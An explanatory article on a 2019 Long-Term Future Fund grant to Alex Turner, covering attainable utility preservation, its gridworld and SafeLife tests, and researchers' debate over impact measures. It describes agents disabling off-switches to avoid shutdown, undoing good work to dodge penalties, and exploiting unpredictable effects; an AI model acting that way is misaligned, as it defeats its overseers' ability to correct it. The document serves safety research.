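# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grant to Alex Turner for research on impact measures

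## The grant and the reasons given for it

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced a grant of $30,000 to Alex Turner, a third-year PhD student in computer science at Oregon State University. The LTFF pools donations and makes grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects, many of them for artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. It is one of the EA Funds, which at the time belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation that supports the effective altruism movement. Turner, who writes as TurnTrout on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, was working on ways to limit how much an AI agent changes its surroundings. In the published write-up of the grant, fund manager Oliver Habryka said he admired how Turner worked but expected little from the research direction.

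Researchers in this area usually picture an agent as something that takes actions in an environment and collects a score. The reward function assigns the score, so it defines what designers train or build the agent to pursue. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. Designers rarely manage to put everything they care about into the reward function. If they reward a robot only for carrying a box across a room quickly, the optimal policy may run through a vase. The broken vase is a side effect, which is a change to the environment that the task did not call for and the designers would not want. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they could never list everything the robot should leave alone. An impact measure is a formula for how much an agent changes its environment. Designers use it to penalize large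 changes of any kind, to try to avoid needing such a list.

Turner's application also relied on the terms corrigibility and mild optimization. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. Designers can't assume an agent will have it, because an agent that has been switched off usually collects no more reward. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal to a sufficient degree without pushing it to the extreme. The standard example of the extreme is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns every resource it can reach into them. A mild optimizer with the same goal would make a reasonable number and stop. A good impact measure might help with both corrigibility and mild optimization, because resisting shutdown and converting the planet into paperclips are both very large changes.

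### The April 2019 round

The fund took applications for about a month early in 2019. After receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000, the managers reopened applications for another two weeks. Almost 100 people and organisations applied. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants totalling $923,150 on the Effective Altruism Forum. CEA still had to check each recommendation against its charitable objectives and its legal and practical constraints.

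CEA paid 21 of the recommended grants, worth $875,150, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report, *April 2019* (2019). Turner's grant was paid at the recommended amount. CEA did not pay the other two, worth $48,000. One was $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout among people in the effective altruism and existential risk communities. It did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and CEA later declined a revised version as outside the fund's historical scope. Lee's project found a private donor. The other was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to mathematics olympiad winners, which a private donor funded before CEA had decided.

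The payout report gives a payout date of 21 March 2019, but the April forum post described every grant as still awaiting CEA's checks. The March date therefore probably identifies the grant round rather than the day CEA paid. The fund did not publish the date Turner received the money.

The five voting managers were Habryka, Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Matt Fallshaw. Habryka explained in the forum comments that they first scored applications from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, then held video calls to discuss every application with at least one supporter. Nearly every grant they made had two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3. Some managers felt that this favoured proposals that everyone mildly liked but nobody loved, so late in the review they tried a second method. Each manager could allocate 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, subject to a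 colleague's veto, and suggest allocations for a further share. Each method selected one grant that the other did not, and the managers went with the second. They published no scores for Turner, so Habryka's writeup is one manager's reasoning. He warned in the comments that his writeups gave only a fraction of the fund's assessment.

### What Turner asked for

Turner summarized the project as building towards a "Limited Agent Foundations" thesis on mild optimization and corrigibility. Agent foundations is mathematical research into how idealized agents reason and act, and is associated mainly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Turner was funding his studies by working as a teaching assistant. He wanted more time for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, and asked for one or more terms of funding. The spring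 term was due to start on 1 April.

As evidence of his ability, Turner cited an impact measure he had designed the previous summer, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes actions that change the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. He had set out to find an equation for what it means for an agent to change its environment, and to implement it so that a paperclip maximizer would make only a few thousand paperclips. He believed that AUP went a long way towards solving both problems. He arrived at it when he stopped asking which effects count as impactful and asked instead how to keep agents from "overfitting" their environments, which roughly means reshaping the world so closely around one goal that it becomes less fit for others.

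Turner planned to work on more than AUP during the grant. He meant to produce publishable material for his thesis and to think hard about the parts of MIRI's machine learning agenda that deal with corrigibility and mild optimization. He wrote that, although he was excited about AUP, he wanted to lay the groundwork for understanding several alignment problems.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka wrote 14 of the round's writeups and tried in each to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even when others would have been easier to defend in public. In Turner's, he first described how Turner had entered the field, by working through many mathematics textbooks, reviewing them on LessWrong and asking readers early on what to study next. Habryka also liked that Turner had started work on important sub-problems without first finishing the background reading that people commonly prescribe.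 Turner had also written up his hypotheses clearly, sought criticism early and quite quickly made novel contributions to the study of impact measures, on which he had recently collaborated with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

However, Habryka thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he saw as the core problems of alignment, and he had spoken to various researchers who agreed. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process, not of the research direction.

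The fund manager went ahead with the recommendation because other people in the field, whose judgment he trusted, were excited about Turner's work on impact measures. He wrote that without their endorsement, he thought he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of this size. He would then have worried that the grant might draw attention away from approaches he found more promising, and that it might dilute the field by bringing in philosophical assumptions he considered dubious. He added that he was mostly deferring to others, because he did not spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view here.

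A funder can reasonably support a researcher's process while doubting its current direction. A doctoral student will probably change topic more than once, but the habits of writing up early and asking for criticism carry over, so a grant partly funds work on problems the student has not yet chosen. Habryka also hoped that other newcomers would follow a similar path, which would be useful even if impact measures failed.

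But choosing a problem is part of the process too. If Habryka was right about impact measures, Turner's way of working had led him to a poor problem, and this should count at least a little against that way of working. Habryka also wasn't praising process alone, since the novel contributions that impressed him were on impact measures. Nor could Turner spend the money however he liked, because Habryka told grantees to spend it, in some fashion, on the project they had applied for. This restriction is less of a problem because the application was broad. It named corrigibility and mild optimization as its subjects, and Turner could pursue them without relying entirely on AUP.

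Habryka's argument is more coherent if Turner's record was his reason to fund the work and the endorsements removed his fear that it would do some harm to the field. On that reading, he could keep his low expectations of impact measures and still recommend the grant, as long as he trusted other people more than himself on whether the direction was a dead end.

Habryka's case for the grant relied a good deal on people he did not name. He reported that some researchers shared his pessimism and others were enthusiastic, but he did not say how many were on each side or what the enthusiasts' arguments were. A donor also could not tell whether the enthusiasts had worked with Turner or had formed their opinions separately. In the same round, Alex Zhu named a MIRI researcher, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had recommended another grantee, David Girardo, and said that MIRI researchers would assess the quality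 of Girardo's work. Habryka named no referee for Turner and described no such arrangement.

Habryka defended this kind of reliance on practical grounds in the forum comments. All five managers were volunteers, and he estimated that judging an unfamiliar applicant properly took at least five extra hours, and often ten. He also said that he adjusted for the referee. He counted a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen in one applicant's favour, but gave it less weight because he did not know how freely Cowen handed out referrals. Donors could also judge Turner's ability for themselves, since his reviews and posts were public. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a forum thread about the fund's next round in August 2019, one commenter observed that Turner and David Manheim seemed to be the only independent AI safety researchers funded in either round with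 much of an online presence. Habryka replied that active online contributors usually excited him, but that few of them applied.

The value of the research direction was the part of the case that could not be verified, which is tolerable for a grant of this size. When informed people disagree about a direction, a funder can reasonably support it even if the optimists are in the minority. If they are wrong, the losses are $30,000, some months of a student's time, and whatever attention other people give the work. Still, the fund could easily have published one or two of the optimists' arguments.

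### Reactions and later assessments

The forum post drew more than 200 comments, many of them about Habryka's candour. One commenter found the writeups more transparent and informative than a typical report from GiveWell, the charity evaluator. Others were hostile, mostly towards the novels for olympiad winners, the grant to Lee and the $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. One sceptic went through eleven grants by name, but not Turner's. Another commenter, who had at least skimmed the whole discussion, counted four grants totalling $138,000 about which several people had unresolved concerns. These were the novels, a grant to the forecasting platform Metaculus and two grants to people without a specific project. Turner's was probably not one of those two, since he had a thesis topic. The critics thus added little to Habryka's own doubts about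 Turner's grant. Turner took up those doubts himself in a public question on LessWrong about the case against impact measures.

In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere tried to find out how the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had turned out, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and consulted few other people, aiming for 80% of the value in 20% of the time. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest and sorted the other 23 as follows.

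| Sempere's verdict | Money granted | Number of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 | 6 |
| Met expectations | $147,250 | 5 |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 3 |
| Unsuccessful | $110,000 | 3 |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 6 |
| All rated grants | $803,650 | 23 |

Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, though perhaps right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes. The rate depends heavily on how one counts the six grants he had too little information to judge. Eleven grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% of all 23 but 65% of the 17 he could judge. He warned that some projects with no visible results had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

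Sempere published only two individual ratings, for the video maker Robert Miles and for Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who ran a community centre in Moscow. He kept the rest private to avoid embarrassing grantees with judgments that might be mistaken. Turner's rating, if he received one, is not public, and he may have been among the five grantees Sempere left out. Sempere also found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to fare significantly better, which is relevant to Turner because he had designed AUP before he applied to the fund.

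Habryka recommended a second $30,000 grant in January 2020, to cover living expenses and tuition while Turner studied when and why AI designs seek power over their environment. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, he reprinted and updated the 2019 writeup. He was still sceptical of impact measures but "substantially more open" to insights from that area, and more confident that Turner understood its philosophical problems. He also added the argument that a promising approach many people doubt can be the better one to fund, because other researchers are less likely to do the work anyway.

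*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on sixteen months of grants, includes Habryka's list of further awards. The list starts in 2020 and omits the 2019 grant, so a reader who begins there could easily mistake a later $30,000 grant for the 2019 one. There were three $30,000 grants, none of them from 2023.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | $30,000 | Thesis on mild optimization and corrigibility |
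| January 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power |
| 2021 | $30,000 | Formalizing the problem of avoiding side effects |
| 2022 | $31,500 | Supplement to a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| 2023 | $115,411 | Steering vectors, for a team that Turner led |
| 2023 | $220,000 | A year's stipend for research on shard theory and interpretability |

Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its output. Shard theory is an account of how training gives an agent its values, and interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained model. The fund had approved the $220,000 but not yet paid it when the 2023 report came out. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner*, a page from a sister fund with the same grantmakers, dates the award to 1 January 2023 and lists one paper from it so far. The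 grantmakers conceded that the stipend was high by their standards and justified it by the quality of Turner's earlier research and what he could earn in industry.

Habryka's position in 2023 was much the same as in 2019, though the contrast between his doubts about the research and his support for the grants was sharper. He still disagreed quite strongly with the directions Turner had pursued for most of his career, including the work on power-seeking, and he regretted that its formal style had led people to read too much into the results. Yet he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner kept finding more of interest than Habryka had expected in approaches Habryka had thought fruitless, and Habryka wanted to reward work that showed him to be at least partly wrong. He was judging his own recommendations, which limits the value of his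 verdict as evidence. It still carries some weight, because he began as a doubter and because Turner had by then changed subject several times, as one would hope of a researcher funded for the way he worked.

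## How attainable utility preservation works and how it was tested

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) set out AUP. The paper first appeared in February 2019, shortly before the fund's April round. It treats the design of a reward function as a game with several rounds. In each round, the designers write or correct the reward function, the agent follows the policy that maximizes it, and the designers see what went wrong. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can redirect it in the next round, but correcting its reward function won't restore any expensive equipment it broke on the way.

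The agent needs to remain able to pursue the correct goal before anyone has specified it, so AUP protects the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Spilt paint hinders any goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders any goal that needs what the machine makes. An agent that avoids such changes will probably remain able to pursue the correct goal too.

### Building the formula

The method uses a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an agent and its environment. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.996, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250.

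The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. AUP also needs an action that does nothing, written ∅.

The designers first write the primary reward function, R, for the task itself. They then supply some auxiliary reward functions, which define the other goals. They can choose these at random, and the correct goal need not be among them. For n auxiliary functions with Q-values Q₁ to Qₙ, the penalty for taking action a in state s is:

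Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Each term is the amount by which the action raises or lowers the best score the agent could get on one auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. The size of the sum depends on arbitrary units, because doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty without changing what the agent can do. The designers correct for this with a scaling term. If all the auxiliary rewards are positive, they can use the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals after doing nothing:

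Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximizes the following reward instead of R:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The weight λ sets how much the penalty matters. At zero, the agent ignores the penalty. Turner and colleagues loosely interpreted a higher λ as a stronger suspicion that R is wrong. If λ is above 1, the agent will not finish a task that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can achieve none of the auxiliary goals once the episode is over, so the penalty equals the scale and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ.

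The formula measures the agent's abilities rather than people's, even though a broken vase matters because its owner has lost it. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the reason for this choice. Designers know which actions a robot can take, but they would struggle to list everything a person can do. He argued that there is a limit to how much people can lose if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. AUP's usefulness therefore depends on some corrigibility that the designers achieve by other means.

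### Choosing a baseline

An impact measure needs something to compare the agent's effects with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided the problem into a choice of baseline and a choice of how to measure deviation from it. Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state:

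Relative reachability penalty = average over all states x of max(reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x now, 0)

AUP uses arbitrary reward functions where relative reachability uses states. It comes close to relative reachability if the designers supply one auxiliary function per state, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and penalize only decreases in the agent's ability to earn those rewards.

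The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish is moving towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can never return to the starting state. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt.

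A second option, the inaction baseline, is the state the world would have been in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the belt is carrying a vase towards a fall and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it, the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact, because the vase breaks in the baseline world. The agent can do best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues called offsetting.

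AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, at the same time as it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

The stepwise baseline also has a flaw, which AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised with an example from later work by Krakovna. An agent opens the front door to leave a house, and wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. The baseline is what happens if the agent does nothing from then on, which includes the broken vase. Closing the door changes what the agent can achieve compared with that baseline, so the agent is penalized. The same rule that stops the agent from undoing its good work therefore discourages it from preventing harm it has set in motion. Turner said he did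 not yet know a clean way to separate the two cases.

Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that when an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilt it anyway.

### Why gains in ability count

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything. Compared with that, disabling the off-switch would greatly increase its abilities, so AUP penalizes it.

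Counting gains is not enough if the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose γ is 0.996 and the single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on. The designers will shut the agent down after two steps unless it disables the switch first. Disabling the switch immediately has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Turner and colleagues put the value of doing nothing on the first step at 0.996/(1 − 0.996) = 249. The penalty is the difference, 1. Dividing it by a scale of 249 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 leaves about 0.003, which will not deter an agent that can get a reward of 1 by reaching its goal.

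Doing nothing has a Q-value of 249 here, although it leads to shutdown and should be worth almost nothing. This is because a Q-value assumes the best possible behaviour after the first action, and the best way to stay on is to disable the switch on the second step. The formula therefore compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later. Strictly, the agent would never be off in either case, so the gap should arguably be 0, which makes the deterrent even weaker.

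Looking several steps ahead solves this. The agent uses a model of its environment to predict two futures, called rollouts. In one it disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps, and in the other it does nothing throughout. The first rollout ends with the agent still on and an auxiliary Q-value of 250, while the second ends with it off and a value of 0. The penalty rises from 1 to 250, which is about 0.67 with the same scale and weight. Reaching the goal adds roughly another 0.67 because it ends the episode. The total penalty of about 1.34 exceeds the reward of 1, so the agent does better to accept shutdown.

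Krakovna and colleagues found the same effect of counting gains when they used the inaction baseline. With both AUP and relative reachability, agents disabled the off-switch when the penalty covered only losses, and left it alone when the penalty also covered gains. They also warned that penalizing gains can make it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

### The gridworld experiments

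Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time or stays put.

- **Options:** the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where the agent cannot get it out.
- **Damage:** a person paces across the route, and the agent should not bump into them.
- **Correction:** the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch, which it should leave alone.
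- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and should not put it back.
- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not stop it.

The agent earned 1 for completing the task. If the agent caused the side effect, the researchers deducted 2 from a separate score that it never saw. By default they used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. Training lasted 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps. The agent moved at random for the first 4,000 and mostly followed what it had learned for the other 2,000. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67.

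One version, model-free AUP, learned by trial and error and looked only one step ahead. The full version had a perfect model of its environment and planned nine steps ahead, using the auxiliary Q-values that the model-free version had learned. The researchers also varied the full version's design choices one at a time. An agent passed if it achieved the best available outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
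|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP penalizing losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

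The failures mostly follow from the design choices. The agent with the inaction baseline put the vase back, the one with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet, and the one penalized only for losses in attainable utility disabled the off-switch. Model-free AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, at which point it gained nothing by reaching the goal.

Relative reachability did worse than AUP, but this is weak evidence for AUP's central idea of preserving the ability to pursue other goals. The researchers had tested relative reachability with two known handicaps, an inaction baseline and a penalty on losses alone. They expected it to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. Krakovna and colleagues found some support for this when they compared the measures on three gridworlds in a revised version of their paper. With the stepwise baseline, agents using either measure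 did not interfere with the sushi, put the vase back or push a box into a corner.

AUP has a clearer advantage in computation. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which means a million values for a world with only 1,000 states. AUP needs one set of Q-values for each auxiliary function.

The most surprising result was that AUP needed only five random auxiliary functions to discourage side effects. If an agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have had to draw an enormous number of random functions to find one that did this. They took the result as evidence that these abilities are correlated, so an action that damages one often damages many. Turner told AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal explanation for this, and his search for one led to his later theorems on power-seeking. However, these gridworlds had only dozens of states,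 and a larger world could easily have needed many more functions.

### The SafeLife experiments

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). SafeLife has randomly generated levels with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. The agent moves around the grid, creates and destroys cells, and earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The reward function ignores green patterns, which the agent can easily destroy along the way. The researchers measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent.

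In a world this large, goals that gave every state its own random value would have taken far too long to learn, so the researchers generated a single auxiliary function from images of the levels. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps to collect the images. The researchers then used them to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each image to one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version dropped the scaling term and used no rollouts.

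Turner and his coauthors compared AUP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. For each of four tasks, they generated four sets of eight levels and normally trained each agent five times per set. Agents trained for five million steps, or six million on the task with additional green cells. They were tested on the same levels used for training.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO's | AUP's reward relative to PPO's |
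|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey patterns, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects on every task and lowered the reward on only one. The researchers suggested that the penalty might happen to guide learning, which would explain why agents with the penalty sometimes did better at the original task. The size of the benefit is less certain. In further runs on the first task with the same settings, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half its side effects, a much smaller reduction than in the table. Results also varied with the levels the researchers happened to generate.

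A simpler method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value, beat AUP on side effects in two of the tasks. It earned less reward than AUP in every task, and usually none when new cells appeared at random. AUP is more flexible because it penalizes easily reversible actions only lightly. The researchers proved that if an agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its attainable utility differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. With SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, this limit is 1 for states one step apart and about 8.75 for states ten steps apart, while the largest possible difference between any two states is about 33.

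Turner and colleagues described the auxiliary function as randomly generated, which is only loosely true. Nobody chose it to protect green cells, but the autoencoder had learned it from regularities in the levels. They also tested a more random function, which assigned random weights to the pixels in a shrunken image. That function cut side effects by 48% on the task with randomly appearing cells and did little on the others. The experiments therefore support the claim that one uninformed goal can be enough, provided it captures some structure in the environment.

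Adding auxiliary functions helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight gave worse results than one, and the researchers could not explain why. The penalty weight, λ, also had to be tuned carefully, because the agent became more cautious when they raised its final value to 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

### A later extension

Turner included the gridworld and SafeLife experiments in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Overman and Bayati identified three limits of the original method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026). It requires computing Q-values for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to set λ for a desired level of safety, and gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Turner and colleagues had suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent did something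 useful, which depends on someone noticing when λ is too low.

Overman and Bayati kept the sum of absolute differences from a cautious default action, but replaced the Q-values with any numerical scores. The scores could come from a smaller language model that reviews the agent's proposed actions, for example. They also adjusted λ after each action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here the loss runs from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for the worst, α is the average loss the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015. The changes to λ therefore cancel out over one action with a loss of 1 and nineteen harmless ones, for which the average loss is the target of 0.05. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss ends up at or below the target even if an adversary chooses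 the situations, provided that the default action is always harmless and every other action changes at least one score.

Overman and Bayati compared a fixed λ with an adjustable one in a gridworld where an agent had to cross a landscape without harming wildlife, which was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With a fixed λ, the agent caused harm on 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62. With an adjustable λ, it caused harm on 22.9% of steps and earned 70, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs. They had designed this world to show the advantage of adjusting λ, so the result illustrates that advantage but doesn't establish how large it would be elsewhere. In tests on language-model agents, the rate of bad outcomes also stayed close to the target.

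Part of AUP's appeal was that it was meant to spare designers from defining side effects in advance, but the new method's guarantee requires someone to define the loss and detect it after the agent acts. Overman and Bayati also acknowledged that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to preventing very rare catastrophes.

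## The debate over impact measures and the work Turner credited to the fund

On 10 April 2019 Turner quoted Habryka's doubts on LessWrong and asked what intuitions, experience and facts lay behind this kind of pessimism. He promised not to argue the other side in the post, and to push back in the comments only to clarify what people meant.

He distinguished two reasons for expecting little from work on impact measures. Researchers might be unable to find a good measure, or they might find one that turned out to be of little use. Finding a working measure would address only the first concern.

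Habryka wrote none of the main answers, so the thread's reasons for doubt are those of other researchers and may not be the ones that persuaded Habryka.

### Turner's own list

Turner gave himself five minutes to write down reasons for pessimism that he either agreed with or thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise. Most were about whether impact measures would be useful. Knowing how to measure impact probably wouldn't tell researchers how to get an AI to pursue human values, or how to understand an agent that is itself part of the world it acts on. It also wasn't clear how low-impact agents would help humanity reach a stable and good future. Developers under competitive pressure might skip the measure, because it would take time to implement, use extra computing power and lengthen training if they started with a very cautious agent and gradually made it less cautious.

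Turner thought impact measures would probably matter most in a world where people could build powerful AI but not align it. Everyone would then have to keep using the measure, and keep it strict, until somebody found a way out of this situation. The first developer to allow too much impact, or to drop the measure, would cause a catastrophe for everyone.

A few items concerned whether a good measure was possible. A measure might work cleanly only for very powerful agents, or it might miss harmful actions unless the agent could predict their effects about as well as a person can. A less clean measure might also make it much harder to get useful work out of the agent.

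The last item came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who doubted that AI would go wrong in one dramatic event. He thought it more likely that AI would make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people had to rely on AI to achieve anything and could no longer choose their own direction. People would then want AI to help by negotiating agreements, improving institutions and designing better-aligned AI. All of these are meant to have large effects, so Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involved more impact than the intended ones. He thought people would need low impact if they could build an AI that would transform the world, had all decided not to, and mainly feared doing so by accident. He considered that situation coherent but quite unlikely.

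AUP does not obviously answer Christiano's objection, because it compares one agent's action with doing nothing. Thousands of systems could each pass that test while their combined effect was disastrous. Turner described such a future in the introduction to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. In that scenario, small firms deploy thousands of narrow systems that compete for people's attention and money. Nobody can easily remove them, and humanity effectively loses control, even though no single system has to seize power.

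### What other researchers answered

Turner's own list was mostly about usefulness, but several of the answers questioned whether a general measure could exist. Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Turner for AXRP, argued that every action changes the world enormously at the physical level. Any computer that does important work gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually changes the weather. People who wait for a program to finish do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. Filan thought an impact measure would therefore need to represent the world much as people do when they judge what matters. If designers could teach an AI that representation, they might as well teach it human values directly instead of using an impact measure. He called this an impression rather than a belief, and could not quite convince himself that no good method existed.

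Victoria Krakovna, who had developed relative reachability, was most concerned about a similar problem. Most random goals in the real world would reward particular arrangements of air molecules, so an AUP agent with random auxiliary functions would mostly protect things nobody cares about. Designers could limit what the agent perceives, but an agent that cannot detect air molecules may also fail to detect poisonous gas. She suspected that no measure could be both useful and wholly independent of human values.

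She did not think this was fatal, because a measure only has to be easier to design than a full account of human values. Researchers had already built a method that learns what to leave alone from the starting state of the environment. As Turner and colleagues later explained, if a room contains intact vases, people must have taken care not to break them. Designers could also choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues similarly suggested training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using those three goals as the auxiliary functions when it takes on a more ambitious task.

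Krakovna's second concern was butterfly effects. Taking a different route to work may change which people are born, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. People get around this by holding each other responsible only for effects they could easily predict. If designers gave an agent the same exemption, it might deliberately work through unpredictable effects to avoid the penalty. The easiest remedy she could see was to restrict the agent's ability to model the consequences of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

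She was less worried about chaos in general. In a chaotic world nobody can reverse anything exactly, but an agent can still preserve options. Breaking a vase makes it harder to achieve a goal that needs vases, even if every other detail of the world also changes. She thought the most informative next step was to test impact measures beyond gridworlds, for example on Atari games.

The SafeLife experiments tested roughly this, and the results partly support her. Chaos alone did not make AUP fail, but random pixel weights mostly worked less well than the autoencoder, as one would expect if arbitrary goals mostly track irrelevant details. SafeLife has nothing like the air molecules in Krakovna's example, so it is probably an easier test than the real world.

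Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, expected impact measures to work in toy models but fail in the real world, where negative side effects are too complex to define easily. He thought AUP tried to get around this by preventing only catastrophic side effects. Even if it succeeded, he argued, people could not safely use such an AI to invent a better widget or advance someone's career, because it might still cause serious harm. They would have to reserve it for reducing existential risk, where lesser harms might be worth accepting. He added that researchers often did not say whether they were aiming for AI that was safe for general use or only safe enough for that narrow purpose.

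Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, pointed to a trade-off he had described in March 2019. He wanted an impact measure to be objective, meaning that it does not depend on human values, safe enough to prevent any catastrophe, and compatible with useful work. He expected a measure that met the first two goals to rule out much useful work. Suppose an AI could eradicate malaria. A measure based only on the size of the change would score this the same as an equally large disaster, so its designers would have to forbid both or allow both.

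Vaniver, also a LessWrong contributor, objected to treating impact as a separate problem, because dividing a problem in two helps only if researchers can solve each part without the other. He thought impact measures would probably be part of a complete solution to alignment, but that working on them separately would not bring it closer. An agent told to score high on a goal and low on an impact measure is safe only if the designers have specified both correctly.

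Vaniver also gave the best argument for funding the work anyway, which is that trying to build an impact measure can show how alignment problems depend on each other. He had learned from relative reachability how much human judgment goes into deciding which states of the world count as different. Researchers might find it easier to teach an AI how different two outcomes are than which one is better. On this view, the research could be worth the money even if nobody deployed an impact measure.

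### Reframing Impact

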